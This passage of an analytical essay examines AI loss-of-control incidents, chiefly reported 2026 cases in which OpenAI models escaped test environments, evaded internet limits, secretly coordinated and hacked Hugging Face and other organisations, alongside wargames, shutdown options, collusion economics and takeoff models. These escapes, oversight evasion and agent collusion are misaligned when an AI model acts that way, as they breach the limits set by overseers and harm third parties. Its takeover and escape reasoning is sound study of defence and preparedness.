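OpenAI also had more than six weeks' warning, and it admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. thezvi quotes a journalist's report that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company's Confidential Info* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

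Better monitoring could therefore have removed most of the nine-day delay. But thezvi argues that the model made little effort to hide its activity from OpenAI. A superintelligence planning a takeover would probably try much harder, so its attack could go unexplained for longer than nine days.

Detection also helps only if the people who have to act find out about it. An AI accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, but the Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September, 84 days later. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations possibly affected by its models' misbehaviour and was still reviewing past activity. Some of those organisations may not have known of the problem until OpenAI told them.

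### Finding out who is responsible

Hugging Face suspected from the start that an AI agent was acting on its own, but did not learn whose agent it was until the following week. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, someone had reported the break-in to the authorities before either Hugging Face or OpenAI understood it. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

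People could still disagree about who was to blame even when they knew the facts. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by WTOP News, objected to the idea that an AI had gone rogue, because people had chosen to switch off its safeguards. In a larger crisis this dispute would affect the response, since a government would treat a careless company, a hostile state and an AI that nobody controlled differently.

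*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran to see how the American government might handle such a crisis. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials of the National Security Council, who advise the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

The "Robot Insurgency" scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks hit other countries, and at first nobody knew who was responsible. One week later in the scenario, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

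What participants wanted to do in the first stage depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent others, for example around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

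A government can't mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. If it wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, it could make an enemy of the country whose help it most needs against the AI. The AI might encourage that mistake by making its attack look like it came from China.

Participants identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could start on these before its investigators had finished.

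The scenario gave participants the answer after a week, so the exercises don't show how long attribution would take. OpenAI needed up to nine days to trace an attack by its own models, with full access to its records. A government investigating a foreign company's AI would start with much less access to records.

### Agreeing on a response

Participants in RAND's exercises also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that the AI might use. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. Uncertainty about further attacks made participants favour more aggressive action, even when they knew it would cause disruption.

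They had trouble choosing what to shut down because they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could switch off only those, or how much harm a shutdown would do. They fell back on an official list of critical sectors. Companies, some of them foreign, own most of the machines, and the government would need their help at short notice.

Smith and colleagues also recorded what else participants lacked:

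- people who could analyse an AI model quickly, since most of the expertise is in private companies;
- communications that the AI could not have compromised;
- backup systems for finance, food and health care;
- a way to attack the AI;
- a private channel to the Chinese government, set up before the crisis;
- a plan.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. That judgement deserves some caution, because the scenario fixed in advance how far the agents had spread, and no opponent reacted to the participants' decisions. The exercises are better evidence about what officials would need than about who would win.

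A single company can decide much faster than a group of governments. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had taken an internal model offline because the model kept breaking out of its test environment. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in training got around OpenAI's limits on internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

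OpenAI took days to react in September, whereas it had taken months to react to the warning signs in May. Companies seem to respond faster after a serious scare. But each of these companies was deciding about its own models, and neither had to persuade a rival to do the same.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that such pauses achieve little unless others join in. The post guesses that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, because that company's staff, investors and computing suppliers would move to competitors. It would prefer companies to promise to slow down if all their competitors agree, and to work out the details beforehand. The 10% figure is about the pace of the whole industry, though, and a company that pauses can still prevent an accident with its own model.

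### RAND's three emergency options

If an AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider extreme measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect. He assumed that the AI threatened humanity and could survive without humans to maintain it.

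The most destructive option uses nuclear explosions in space, which send out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Even then, many of the targeted computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the electromagnetic pulse tenfold. Nobody could find out how well the attack would work without trying it. The attack could also cripple the electricity grids and communications that people needed to keep fighting, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

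Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the internet has no central switch. The government could try to take control of the large networks that carry most traffic between other networks, though most of them are probably abroad. It could also shut down the root servers, which help computers turn the names of websites into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters on American territory. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most names would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses instead.

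Physically disconnecting the network would be harder for the AI to evade. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. A shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it without using the internet.

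The third option is to release specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. It might run on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. But the restrictions that kept the hunter/killer AI under human control might also make it too weak to win, and without them it could become a second rogue AI.

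| Option | Reach | Main cost | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Global only with well over 100 explosions | Ruined infrastructure and a risk of nuclear war | Probably not viable |
| Internet shutdown | Wide but incomplete | Severe harm to the economy and essential services | Might slow or contain the AI, would not remove it |
| Specialised AI tools | Potentially global | Possible loss of control over the tools | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |

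Vermeer concludes that no existing tool would reliably counter such an AI, so prevention is essential. This conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the United States acts alone and without preparation. He left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, although he says these would probably be better when authorities know where the AI is running. If the AI still needed large data centres, their owners could switch them off one by one, provided governments had agreed who would give the order.

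He also thinks that planning with other countries before a crisis could create options that his study excludes. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly recommends that AI developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain their systems, and that developers and governments coordinate across borders. Such preparation shortens the last two parts of the response lag, because people who have already agreed on a plan only have to carry it out.

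### Why a stronger AI might hold back

Institutions would have an easier task if the AI had something to lose by attacking them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks when an AI indifferent to people would choose not to steal everything they own. In his example, the AI wants zinc that people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it.

He begins with an AI that governments are still strong enough to punish. Let H be the harm that a theft does to people and C the cost to them of recovering the zinc and punishing the AI. They will punish a theft only if

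C < H

The AI will buy what it wants rather than steal it if it expects to be punished for stealing and the punishment would leave it worse off than buying. If punishing the AI would hurt people more than the theft does, they will put up with the theft and the AI will steal.

The model treats humanity as a single player, which hides the problem of coordination. Suppose a theft does harm worth 100 and punishing it costs 30, so punishment is worthwhile. If the harm falls equally on five states, each loses 20, and none would pay 30 to punish the AI alone. If they share the cost equally, each pays 6 to avoid a loss of 20. The five states could therefore deter the AI only if they had already agreed how to share the cost.

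Thompson then makes the AI too strong for anyone to punish but gives it rivals of equal strength. People who lose everything to one AI can move to the territory of another that takes less. The first AI can therefore take a large amount S now and only a small amount s in each later year, or take a moderate amount T every year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on something received next year compared with the same thing now. Taking T every year is worth T/(1 − δ) in total, so the AI will show restraint if

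T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

When S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, the AI will hold back if δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67.

The same formula applies if a single AI rules everyone and people can't escape. They have little reason to work if the AI takes everything, so a patient AI would take only a share each year, like a ruler collecting taxes, and leave them enough to keep producing.

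Even an AI with only one chance to take anything might have to bargain, because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. People could produce just enough to live on and make more only if the AI paid in advance. It would pay if it was patient enough to prefer waiting for the goods over ignoring people altogether.

On this account, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they have nowhere to go, and that the AI cares little about the future. Thompson expects an AI that could last indefinitely to be patient. He also warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, a safety measure some researchers have proposed, could make a powerful AI more likely to plunder.

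His argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the AI gains from leaving people in place. Thompson's reason is that an AI could leave ordinary work to people and use its own computing power for harder problems. But it might instead take their land and power stations and run them with robots. Let r be what it would then get each year, which replaces s in the formula:

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − r)

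If r is 4, the same as T, the AI would need a δ of 1, which no AI in the model has. If r is larger than T, no amount of patience would make the AI hold back, since taking everything would give it more both now and later. Its restraint might therefore last only until it became self-sufficient. Even in the hopeful cases where an AI collects taxes, people would have permanently lost control, which counts as a takeover.

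### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also stop one another from building such an AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, any state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished.

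If a state tried to build a superintelligent AI, its rivals would have a reason to stop it, because the state would endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Its rivals would probably start with spying and move on to covert sabotage. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally wider hostilities.

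Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already the default, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations. To keep it stable, states would put data centres far from cities, make clear in advance how they would escalate, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked an ordinary consumer service by mistake.

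Critics doubt that sabotage can deter as reliably as nuclear weapons do. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the AI is finished, and the evidence will come mostly from spies. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance each month of recognising that a project has become dangerous. If the dangerous stage lasts six months, the rival's chance of catching it in time is

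1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

If the stage lasts only two months, the chance of detection falls to 36%. OpenAI was slow to discover what its own models had done in July, which makes a high monthly chance hard to believe. But a foreign intelligence service would presumably watch a suspected superintelligence project more closely than OpenAI watched its tests.

States also have not agreed on a line that a project must not cross. One government might see an attack on a data centre as a measured warning and another as an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defining these thresholds is among the hardest parts of their plan and has no purely technical solution. Sabotage may also only delay the project, since its owner can rebuild or spread the work over more sites.

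Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding a strategic disaster however AI develops, without relying on winning the race or slowing it down. This approach depends less on reading a rival's intentions correctly.

Threats of sabotage between states could also help an escaped AI. Destroying a data centre would remove only the copies running there. States that had spent years preparing to attack one another's computers would also quickly suspect a rival when something failed. If the AI could disguise its attacks as a rival's sabotage, the states might retaliate against each other.

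## Whether institutions with their own AI could keep up

States that suspected one another would also be slow to share AI systems, which could be among their best defences. RAND's hunter/killer AI is an extreme example of such a defence, but ordinary AI tools could also help institutions trace intruders, repair software and test plans. How much they would gain depends on whether people who use AI can match a more capable AI that acts for itself.

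### Short-term and long-term goals

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that institutions with their own AI could probably keep up. They imagined two firms that both use AI engineers and advisers, one with a human chief executive and the other run completely by AI. They doubted that the fully AI firm would have much of an advantage.

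Their argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Designing a bridge, writing a program and winning a game of chess are short-term goals, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. Raising a company's value over ten years or taking over the world is a long-term goal. It takes years of planning involving many people, and nobody can be confident the strategy is good until they have tried it.

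Barak and Edelman accept that someone might build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they think humans would lose control only if such AIs were the only powerful ones in several important fields. If AIs with short-term goals were just as useful, people could use them safely, and a hostile AI would have to defeat people who had their help.

Barak and Edelman give several reasons to think short-term systems would be enough. One is that the world is noisy and often chaotic. Sophisticated forecasts lose their advantage over simple rules as the time horizon grows. Barak and Edelman expect the same of strategy, with extra intelligence helping most over medium time horizons and much less over years.

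They support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large firms 0.85 and mayors 0.6. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because boards and voters choose leaders for many other reasons and the data covers only humans.

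Long-term strategies are also hard to learn. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it when it succeeds. If every step has a chance d of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward after H steps is

(1 − d)^H

A system with a 1% chance of failing at each step gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time, so on tasks of 1,000 steps it almost never receives a reward to learn from. Nobody can replay a war the way a chess program can play millions of games and return to any position to try another move.

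Barak and Edelman add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so people could often use an AI's discoveries without trusting the AI. They also expect a system trained on short tasks to pursue what its training rewarded, so it would have no reason to want to take over the world unless wanting to had helped it with those tasks.

### What has changed since 2022

Some of these premises have held up. Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people in software engineering and hacking, and it has made some of its fastest progress in those fields. But they also wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games, which is no longer true. Companies now use it to train models that work with software tools for hours. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours. Another AI system translated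 a large codebase in under two weeks.

The formula for dead ends shows why long tasks became possible. If the chance of a dead end falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. When dead ends become ten times rarer, tasks about ten times as long therefore become feasible. The obstacle that Barak and Edelman described is real, but the task length at which it matters grows as the systems improve.

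These tasks still end with a result that someone can check, so they count as short-term under Barak and Edelman's definition. Performance on them is weak evidence of whether an AI could run a company or a war for several years better than people.

The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into Barak and Edelman's argument. OpenAI's models were only trying to do well on a test, which is a very short-term goal. Barak and Edelman accepted that short-term systems could be dangerous, but the attack shows that restricting an AI to short-term goals is not enough to make it a safe tool.

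One reader of the essay questioned the distinction because scientists often follow a plan for many years, while some chief executives think mainly about the next quarter. Another reader pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works.

A hostile AI might not need a long-range plan. It could steal money, rent computers, copy itself and then decide what to do next, and each of these steps is a short-term task. Barak and Edelman's point about chaos is therefore less reassuring than their point that people would have AI too.

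Barak and Edelman mention a difficulty with that second point in a footnote about chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines alone. They know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. If the same happened in strategy, people could keep up only by following their own AI's advice, and they would need to be sure that it was acting in their interests.

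### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sets aside the word "intelligence" and distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

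Narayanan and Kapoor divide the loss of control into two steps. An AI's growing capability gives it power, and that power then lets it escape control. Many people who worry about superintelligence think the first step is unavoidable, so they try to make sure a powerful AI has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep growing but think people can stop it from turning into power. For example, a company can give a system only the access it needs for its task, or let it make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. Where people are too slow, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they can automate the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

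The blogger Scott Alexander objected that people did not evolve to win forecasting contests, so we have no reason to think they are close to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their claim had always been about people with tools, so better AI would improve human teams as well.

This answer makes their claim hard to refute, because people who may use any AI can always do as well as the best one by copying its answers. Genewein and colleagues had to limit humans to 2010 technology to avoid the same problem. In a conflict, copying would work only if institutions had an AI about as capable as their opponent and could trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay is least informative about the armed forces.

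Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for important software would help however AI develops. Other measures involve a trade-off. Making powerful models widely available would strengthen defenders against criminals and abusive governments, but they admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Defending against a superintelligence might require people to unite and put AI under central control. Narayanan and Kapoor would still spread the technology cautiously and be ready to change course.

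People who take loss of control more seriously also recommend resilience. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that because the second kind could happen, we should invest immediately in reducing what an AI could attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed some of their views. In September 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard. A year later, after the attack on Hugging Face, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, and had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing.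 They maintain that known methods would have prevented the attack, but no longer treat controlling more capable agents as a solved problem.

They think the incidents support their view that danger will grow gradually, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. This is reassuring about the agents that were caught, but it is much weaker evidence about later systems, because we wouldn't know about any that hid their misbehaviour successfully.

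### Finding and repairing flaws

AI-assisted defence has its best record in software. Fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Although anyone, including criminals, can download fuzzers, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems and can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Google has since added language models to its fuzzers, and draft patches came with the nearly one thousand Linux vulnerabilities that Genewein and colleagues mention.

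A draft patch protects nobody until a programmer has checked it and users have installed it, and an attacker may need only one flaw that remains. Suppose a network has N flaws, defenders have repaired a fraction p of them everywhere, and an attacker has an independent chance q of finding each one. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is

P = 1 − (1 − q(1 − p))^N

The table uses invented values, with 1,000 flaws and a 10% chance of finding each.

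| Share of flaws repaired | Chance that the attacker finds a way in |
|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

Defenders would do better than this if their AI searched for flaws in the same way as the attacker's, because they would tend to repair the ones the attacker was going to find. An AI closely related to the hostile one would therefore be useful to them, as long as it reported everything it found. A more capable attacker could still find flaws that the defenders' AI had missed.

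Institutions could waste much of this advantage by adopting AI late. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt new technology. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. Elsewhere they argue that AI will change the economy gradually because adoption is slow, but slow adoption also leaves defenders vulnerable. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Security later improved, but a superintelligence might not give its opponents time to recover and learn.

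Outside software, attackers may have a larger advantage. Institutions can use AI to screen orders for dangerous DNA, and Kapoor and Narayanan recommend doing so now. But if an engineered disease escaped, even defenders whose AI quickly designed a treatment would still have to make it and deliver it to billions of people. Defenders also can't prepare for dangers that nobody has thought of. By Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, Derek Thompson argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is abnormal partly because even its developers don't know which risks will emerge.

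### How closely other models follow the leader

If the most capable model turned hostile, institutions would have to defend themselves with weaker ones. They could at least use open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in general capability, up from its earlier estimate of three. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

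The lag is probably longer where it matters most. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. A company may also have a stronger unreleased model, which public comparisons would leave out.

A lag in months doesn't measure how much stronger the leader is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level, but by then the best closed model scored 60. One model generation can also be decisive on a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest network, whereas GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time. If AI research became ten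 times faster, a four-month lag would contain as much progress as 40 months do now.

Companies whose closed models had stayed loyal could lend them to governments, and these models would probably be closer to the leading AI in ability than open-weight models are. Institutions also own most of the computers, so they could run far more copies of their models than an escaped AI could run of itself. The extra copies would help with searching software for flaws or watching networks, but they would help less if the hostile AI had found a method that none of the defenders' models could understand.

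### Whether AIs would act together

All of this assumes that the defenders' AI would defend them. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had put its agents in separate test environments and expected them to work alone. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that the agents found a way to communicate, divided the work and shared what they discovered. If AIs cooperated this readily against people, adding more of them to the defence could weaken it.

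In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport warns against reading the agents' messages as evidence of a single conscious being with malicious intent. He thinks the language model was more likely explaining its actions afterwards with familiar ideas from its training data. The agents could still have cooperated effectively without that intent. But they came from one company and faced similar tests, so the incident is weak evidence about whether a rival company's AI would join them.

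Karnofsky's argument that AIs could defeat humanity together has met the objection that even a small difference in goals might divide them. If each wanted to push its own goal to the extreme, they would eventually compete for the same resources. Yet people with different goals form alliances all the time, and two AIs could agree to share what they won. Suppose an AI expects a takeover to succeed with probability p if it joins, and to receive a share worth x if it does and nothing otherwise. If staying loyal is worth v to it, it will join when

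px > v

With p at 0.3 and x at 50, joining is worth 15, so the AI would stay loyal if people offered it more. Different goals matter here mainly because they make x uncertain, since no court would enforce the agreement after a takeover and the stronger AI might keep everything. Institutions could lower p with better security, and might raise v by rewarding an AI that reported a plot. An AI whose goals were nearly the same as the leader's would be harder to win over, because it might gain almost as much from the leader's victory as from its own.

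Conflict among AIs might not save people either. Some animals have benefited from human wars, but humans still hold nearly all the power. Rivalry would help most early on, when an AI threatened by a competitor might expose it before either was strong enough to take over.

People would need only one AI to warn them, provided they believed it. Suppose they consulted five systems, each with a 30% chance of staying silent about a plot. If the systems were independent, the chance that all five would stay silent would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the same hidden fault caused every system's silence, that chance would be 30%. Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

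Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument against restricting AI to a few companies. If everyone relied on one model, a single flaw would expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A government would therefore be safer buying its defensive AI from several developers, and it should be most careful with any model closely related to the AI it was fighting.

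## What the limits mean for the speed of takeoff

A government that relies on its own AI for defence can keep up only if a hostile AI doesn't pull ahead too quickly. Takeoff combines three speeds that people often discuss as one: how fast an AI improves itself, how fast it produces new technology, and how fast it gains power over people and machines.

Each of these can be fast while the others are slow. An AI could redesign its own training methods in a week and still have to wait years for a clinical trial. It could prove hundreds of theorems without gaining any power. Copying itself, stealing passwords or persuading a government to put it in charge of a port could make it more powerful, even if it invented nothing and became no more intelligent. The models that broke into Hugging Face did much of their work within 13 hours, using abilities they already had.

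A slow step delays only the plans that depend on it. For example, slow experiments give people more time to respond if an AI needs a new weapon, but not if it can use an existing one.

### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk sets out six conditions for a fast catastrophe. He defines "fast" as minutes to a couple of weeks, as opposed to a "slow" catastrophe that takes months to years.

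1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs.
3. If it doesn't, it acquires that knowledge quickly.
4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control of something that could cause a catastrophe.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause one reliably.
6. It quickly uses that ability to do harm.

An AI has to meet all the conditions, except that it needs only one of 2 and 3. Luuk describes three ways it could do this. In the first, a system that could cause a catastrophe already exists, and the AI only has to get past whoever authorises its use. In the second, everything the AI needs is on computers, so it can learn by rapid trial and error and take control over a network. In the third, it has to invent and build something physical.

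The evidence is strongest against the third route, because condition 3 is hard to meet when each test takes weeks. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario is most likely to fail on condition 3.

The digital route looks more plausible than it did a few years ago. The models that solved AISI's hardest simulated network met conditions 3 and 4 on a small scale within hours, although getting into a network is much easier than keeping control of it.

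The route through existing weapons depends almost entirely on condition 4. An AI would not have to invent a nuclear missile, for example, but it would have to get one launched. Luuk calls this kind of step a chokepoint, which nobody can complete without an authorisation, facility or material that someone else controls.

His simulations suggest that chokepoints slow a more intelligent agent proportionally more. In the digital setting, the superintelligent researcher was 8.6 times as fast as the regular one, but only 2.8 times as fast once some steps needed a slow approval. If an AI needs 10 days for a project and a person needs 90, the AI is 9 times as fast. If approvals add 50 days for each of them, the AI takes 60 days and the person 140, so the AI is only about 2.3 times as fast. The simulated researchers always waited for approval, but a hostile AI might forge it or trick someone into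 giving it.

If condition 3 or 4 fails, the AI may still cause a catastrophe over months or years. Luuk describes the growth of a superintelligence's abilities as an explosion in slow motion. The delay is useful only if people notice the AI and respond in time. An AI could also cause a catastrophe by accident, without meeting all of Luuk's conditions.

### The self-improvement loop

Condition 1 depends on the first of the three speeds, how fast AI improves. If AI improves slowly, institutions will have years of experience with slightly weaker systems before they face a superintelligence, but if it improves itself very fast, they may have almost none.

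AI researchers make training more efficient, which produces more capable AI, which then helps with research. This loop speeds up by itself if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding the next one slows it down.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth that could follow. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a constant rate k, so

dx/dt = kx

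In hyperbolic growth, the rate itself rises with x:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

If x starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, exponential growth takes x to about 2.7 after two years, while hyperbolic growth takes it to infinity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to eventually flatten the curve into an S shape. Nobody knows whether it will flatten just above human level or far beyond it.

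Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model, this happens if

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

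They estimate the first term at about 1, because training efficiency and the effort that companies put into research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the third term at about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to be at least

1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

A new model that scores one point higher would have to make a company's research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

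To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in early 2025, and models had gained about 16 points since then, so the gain per point was

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. The engineers probably overestimated their productivity, which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is also an average over the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

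A loop can speed up progress a great deal without passing the threshold. Multiplying the three terms gives a strength of about 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. An improvement that people make would then lead to a further improvement 0.56 times as large, which would lead to another, and so on. The total would be

1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

times the original improvement. At a strength of 0.9, it would be ten times. We therefore can't conclude from rapid progress that AI progress has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model and adds that the reverse can happen too: a system may pass the threshold before anyone can see progress speeding up. Governments that wait for a visible acceleration could be too late.

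### What could slow the loop

The oldest objection to a fast takeoff is diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that automating AI research could overcome this in software, because each improvement to the AI would also add to the research workforce.

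A shortage of computing power may be a more serious obstacle. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce its released models. A million extra researchers could do little if they had to wait for the same chips.

The Effective Altruism Forum's summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives figures that show how much this could matter. At the AI laboratory it uses as an example, algorithms improved at a continuous rate of 1.1 per year, while staff grew at 0.85 and computing power at 1.3. If staff were the only input, the return to research would be 1.1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.3, above the threshold of 1. But suppose computing accounts for two-thirds of research and staff for one-third. Total research input then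 grows at

(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15

and the return is 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96. If AI adds only staff, the loop gets only a third of that return, or 0.32. The same data thus support an explosion or rule one out, depending on how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This has happened before, but an experiment on a small model is useful only if its result also holds for a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that some algorithms bring most of their benefit at large scale. If that is a basic fact about AI, researchers will keep needing bigger training runs. The pattern may instead exist because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for algorithms that would use them.

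Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well researchers can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, judged the attempt inconclusive. A company could find out more by giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, but this would be expensive.

Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing power needed then falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, so training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Further progress would depend on the other stage.

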